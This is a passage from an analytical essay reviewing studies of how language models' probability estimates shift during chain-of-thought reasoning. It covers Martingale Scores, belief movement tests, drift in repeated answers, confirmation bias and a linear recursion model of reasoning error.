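In the first row, the model's first forecast was too cautious, and reasoning corrected it. The first forecast was still a mistake by Bayesian standards, because the model could have predicted the correction, but a user should prefer the second forecast. In the second row, the model started with the right probability and reasoning made it overconfident, so a user would do better to ignore the reasoning.

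The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Beliefs moved slightly toward the truth on average, which suggests that some of the first answers were hedged. This improvement disappeared with the stubborn prompt. Settings with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse (higher) Brier scores. In forecasting with chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below 0.25, the score from answering 0.5 to every question. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25.

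He and colleagues say they have demonstrated that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across settings, with statistical controls for the model, the prompt and similar factors. At least part of that correlation has a simpler explanation. The models' forecasts contained very little information about how the questions would turn out. If forecasts contain no such information and the outcomes are evenly split, a forecast at a distance d from 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + d², so anything that moves forecasts further from 0.5 makes them worse. He and colleagues also write that the link with accuracy does not hold in paper review, although in a caption they describe it as holding in all settings. They suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

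A third reading is that the internal steps only compute an answer. In the Kalman filter example, the gradient steps approached the posterior mean along a perfectly predictable path. If the intermediate ratings are stages of such a calculation, a positive slope is not a sign of irrationality, and only the last rating should count as the model's belief.

DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. It showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, and its beliefs moved toward the truth more often. The researchers did not study reinforcement-trained reasoning systematically, citing limited resources. All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Later reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and often abandon an approach partway through, so these slopes may not apply to them.

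### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives another test, designed for people and markets, from the martingale property. It measures the uncertainty of a belief π as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and zero at certainty. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

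The proof takes one line of algebra. If the belief moves from π to π′ in one step, then

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The left side is the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The right side is zero on average because 2π − 1 is known before the step and the expected value of π′ is π.

In one example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and states how likely she thinks it is that both will land heads. She starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it is heads, she moves to 0.5 and then to either 0 or 1, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so her average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 to zero, so her average movement equals the reduction in her uncertainty.

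If a model's belief goes from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 over a chain of reasoning, the movement is 0.03, but uncertainty falls by 0.15, from 0.24 to 0.09. One such chain doesn't show that the model isn't Bayesian, because a Bayesian may sometimes reach confidence in small steps. If it were typical of the model's chains, though, the model would be growing confident too smoothly, with fewer surprises than real calculations should contain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would require 100 chains of this kind.

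Whether beliefs move more or less than uncertainty falls indicates the type of error. In their model of a single update, people who give the prior too much weight or the new information too little change their beliefs by less than their uncertainty falls. People who give the prior too little weight or the new information too much change their beliefs by more. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, they found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Those forecasters therefore tended to drift back toward 0.5, whereas a positive Martingale Score usually means drifting away from it. The comparison is loose because the forecasters were receiving real news.

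The two tests are closely related. If the average belief is 0.5, the average value of (2π − 1)(π − π′) is −2 times the Martingale Score times the variance of the beliefs. A score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give −0.008 per step. The second test can also detect some drifts shared by all the beliefs, which the Martingale Score misses. If beliefs average 0.7 and every one rises by 0.1, the Martingale Score is zero, but movement is on average 0.04 less than the reduction in uncertainty. The second test can't detect bias in moves that start at 0.5, where 2π − 1 is zero, so a model that always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass.

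Rating errors also affect the second test, because they look like extra movement. An independent error of 0.1 in each rating raises measured movement by 0.02 per step but doesn't change the expected reduction in uncertainty. Independent errors would therefore be unlikely to explain a finding of too little movement. The test needs only a belief after every step, which the judge in the Martingale Score experiments already provides. Ratings influenced by later steps would distort this test too.

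### Answering the same question again and again

Researchers can measure a model's beliefs without a judge by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters directly. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this while the model answered the same question many times in a row. In one version, the model was prompted to list 100 letters, each drawn independently from its own probabilities for the answers, and it could read its earlier letters as it went. The letters contain no evidence about the question, so each one is an internal step, and under the martingale property the average forecast should stay the same throughout the list.

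The forecasts of Llama 3.1 8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Those of OLMo 3 7B also drifted at first. Kim and colleagues suggest that the early answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty. For example, if the list so far contains six B's and two D's, the model can continue in those proportions. By contrast, Falck and colleagues found that when models continued long sequences of coin flips, the drift sometimes grew with the length of the continuation.

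A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, as the researchers acknowledge. The property is also a weak requirement here. As in the example of the undated letter, a model can satisfy it while treating its own guesses as facts. For instance, it could draw its first answer from its stated probabilities and then repeat that answer forever.

Kim and colleagues interpret the settled forecast as the model's true belief, which it can't express immediately. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this hard to accept. A seed answer here is one that the model gave to the plain question in a separate run and that the researchers then put at the start of the list.

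| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

Without seeds, the model settled on much worse answers than it gave when asked once. With five seeds, it was almost exactly as accurate as when it answered directly, which would be expected if it mostly continued the pattern of the seeds. The list format may also have caused some of the drift, since it is unusual to ask a model to behave like a random number generator.

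The researchers then fine-tuned the models so that their early forecasts in a list matched their later ones. This greatly reduced the drift but didn't consistently make the stated probabilities more reliable. They note that a model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong.

A preliminary experiment extended the method to written reasoning. OLMo 3.1 32B wrote a series of complete solutions to the same mathematics or science problem, and the researchers compared the average internal representations of earlier and later solutions. These averages also changed most at the beginning of the series. However, they aren't probabilities of an answer, and each step was an entire solution, so the experiment doesn't show how a belief moves within a single chain of thought.

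### Strong first beliefs and the reasoning that follows

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for entrenchment in the content of the reasoning of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They measured a model's first belief by the probabilities it gave to the answer choices without reasoning, and the strength of that belief by their entropy. They then had the model write a rationale and answer again.

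When the first belief was strong, the rationale was more likely to support the same answer, was shorter, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Reasoning rarely corrected the model when its first belief was strong but wrong. These results are correlations between averages of groups of questions with similar entropy, and most come from Mistral on commonsense questions. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual questions, so belief strength predicts any single rationale less well than the correlations suggest.

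Wan and colleagues also tested whether a model would change its first answer after reading another model's rationale for a different one. They used only rationales that seemed to contain enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often the model switched to the answer that the rationale supported.

| Reader and questions | Strong first belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
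| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo, SocialIQA | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral, SocialIQA | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Wan and colleagues take this resistance as a sign of confirmation bias, but a Bayesian would show the same pattern. The other model's rationale comes from outside, so it is an evidence step for the reader. Suppose it favours the other answer by 4 to 1. A Bayesian reader who gave her own answer a probability of 0.9 would lower it to 0.69 and keep her answer. One who started at 0.6 would fall to 0.27 and switch. To show a bias, one would need to know how much weight the rationale should get and find that confident readers gave it less.

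The first stage of their experiment is more suggestive because the model wrote the rationale itself. But the same weights produced both the first answer and the rationale, so the two would often agree even without any bias. This agreement would be harmless if the model treated the rationale as a restatement of what it already believed, but the model makes an error if it counts the rationale as independent support and grows more confident, as in the earlier example of three remarks about one shadow on a scan.

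Wan and colleagues also try to explain why reasoning helps more with mathematics than with common sense. Chain of thought raised Llama's accuracy from 29% to 48% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but only from 71% to 74% on CommonsenseQA. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 71% to 69%. The researchers argue that common sense depends more on recalling facts, and that a first belief can bias what the model recalls. To test this, they compared results on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated facts, with results on a version in which the prompt supplied those facts. Supplying the facts increased the benefit of reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but reduced it from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo.

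They studied only a single round of reasoning, and name models that switch between lines of thought as a subject for further work.

### A linear model of belief during reasoning

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones at inferring hidden rules. The study gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games in which some of the rules were invented. For example, a chess piece might move in a straight line and then shift one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

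The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The version of DeepSeek R1 tested had 32 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek V3, and Grok 3 Mini is much smaller than Grok 2. The errors in the reasoning text are more informative. In most settings, over 80% of failures came from mistakes in solving a subproblem. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as treating card suits as numbers. Templates, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens improved the results, and the reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most of the games.

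To explain why more reasoning can make an answer worse, Jin and colleagues propose a recursion for the model's belief m about the correct answer y*:

gₖ = αₖ (y* − mₖ₋₁) + εₖ

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γₖ gₖ

Here g is the signal the model gets from a reasoning step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to that signal. The number α, between −1 and 1, describes how well the step is aimed at the remaining error, and ε is random noise. The error e = m − y* then follows

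eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ

With γ = 0.25 and α = 1, each step removes a quarter of the error and adds some noise. If α is −0.5 instead, each step multiplies the error by 1.125, so ten steps more than triple it.

When α = 1, this recursion is the mean update of the Kalman filter, with y* + ε as the observation and γ as the gain. It therefore treats every reasoning step as an evidence step that gives the model a new noisy reading of the correct answer. A reasoning step can't provide such a reading for a fact in the world that the input leaves open. The assumption is more reasonable for the result of a calculation, but the noise must also be independent from step to step. A model that mistakes suits for numbers in one step will probably do so in the next, so averaging over more steps won't remove the error.

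Jin and colleagues also state a theorem that the expected squared error first falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is a single best length. The recursion alone doesn't imply this. If γ is constant, every step has the same average aim, and the steps are independent, each step multiplies the expected squared error by one fixed number and adds another. With γ = 0.25, α = 1, a noise variance of 1 and an initial squared error of 4, the expected squared error falls to 2.31, 1.36 and 0.83 over the first three steps, and continues toward 0.14 without ever rising. For the error to turn upward, something has to change along the way; later steps might be aimed less well than earlier ones, for example. That may be true of real chains, but it is an additional assumption.

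The recursion does help to interpret the Martingale Score. For a forecasting question, let y* be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let c be the slope of a regression of outcomes on the model's first beliefs. If those beliefs are correct on average at every level, c is 1. If the model hedges, c is above 1, because outcomes differ more between its high and low forecasts than the forecasts do. If it is overconfident, c is below 1. The recursion then gives a Martingale Score for the first step of

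γα(c − 1)

The score is positive when well-aimed reasoning corrects hedged beliefs, but also when badly aimed reasoning makes overconfident beliefs more extreme. For example, it is 0.05 both when γα = 0.1 and c = 1.5 and when γα = −0.1 and c = 0.5. Researchers can tell the two cases apart on questions with known outcomes by estimating c from the initial beliefs and checking whether the forecasts improve after each step.
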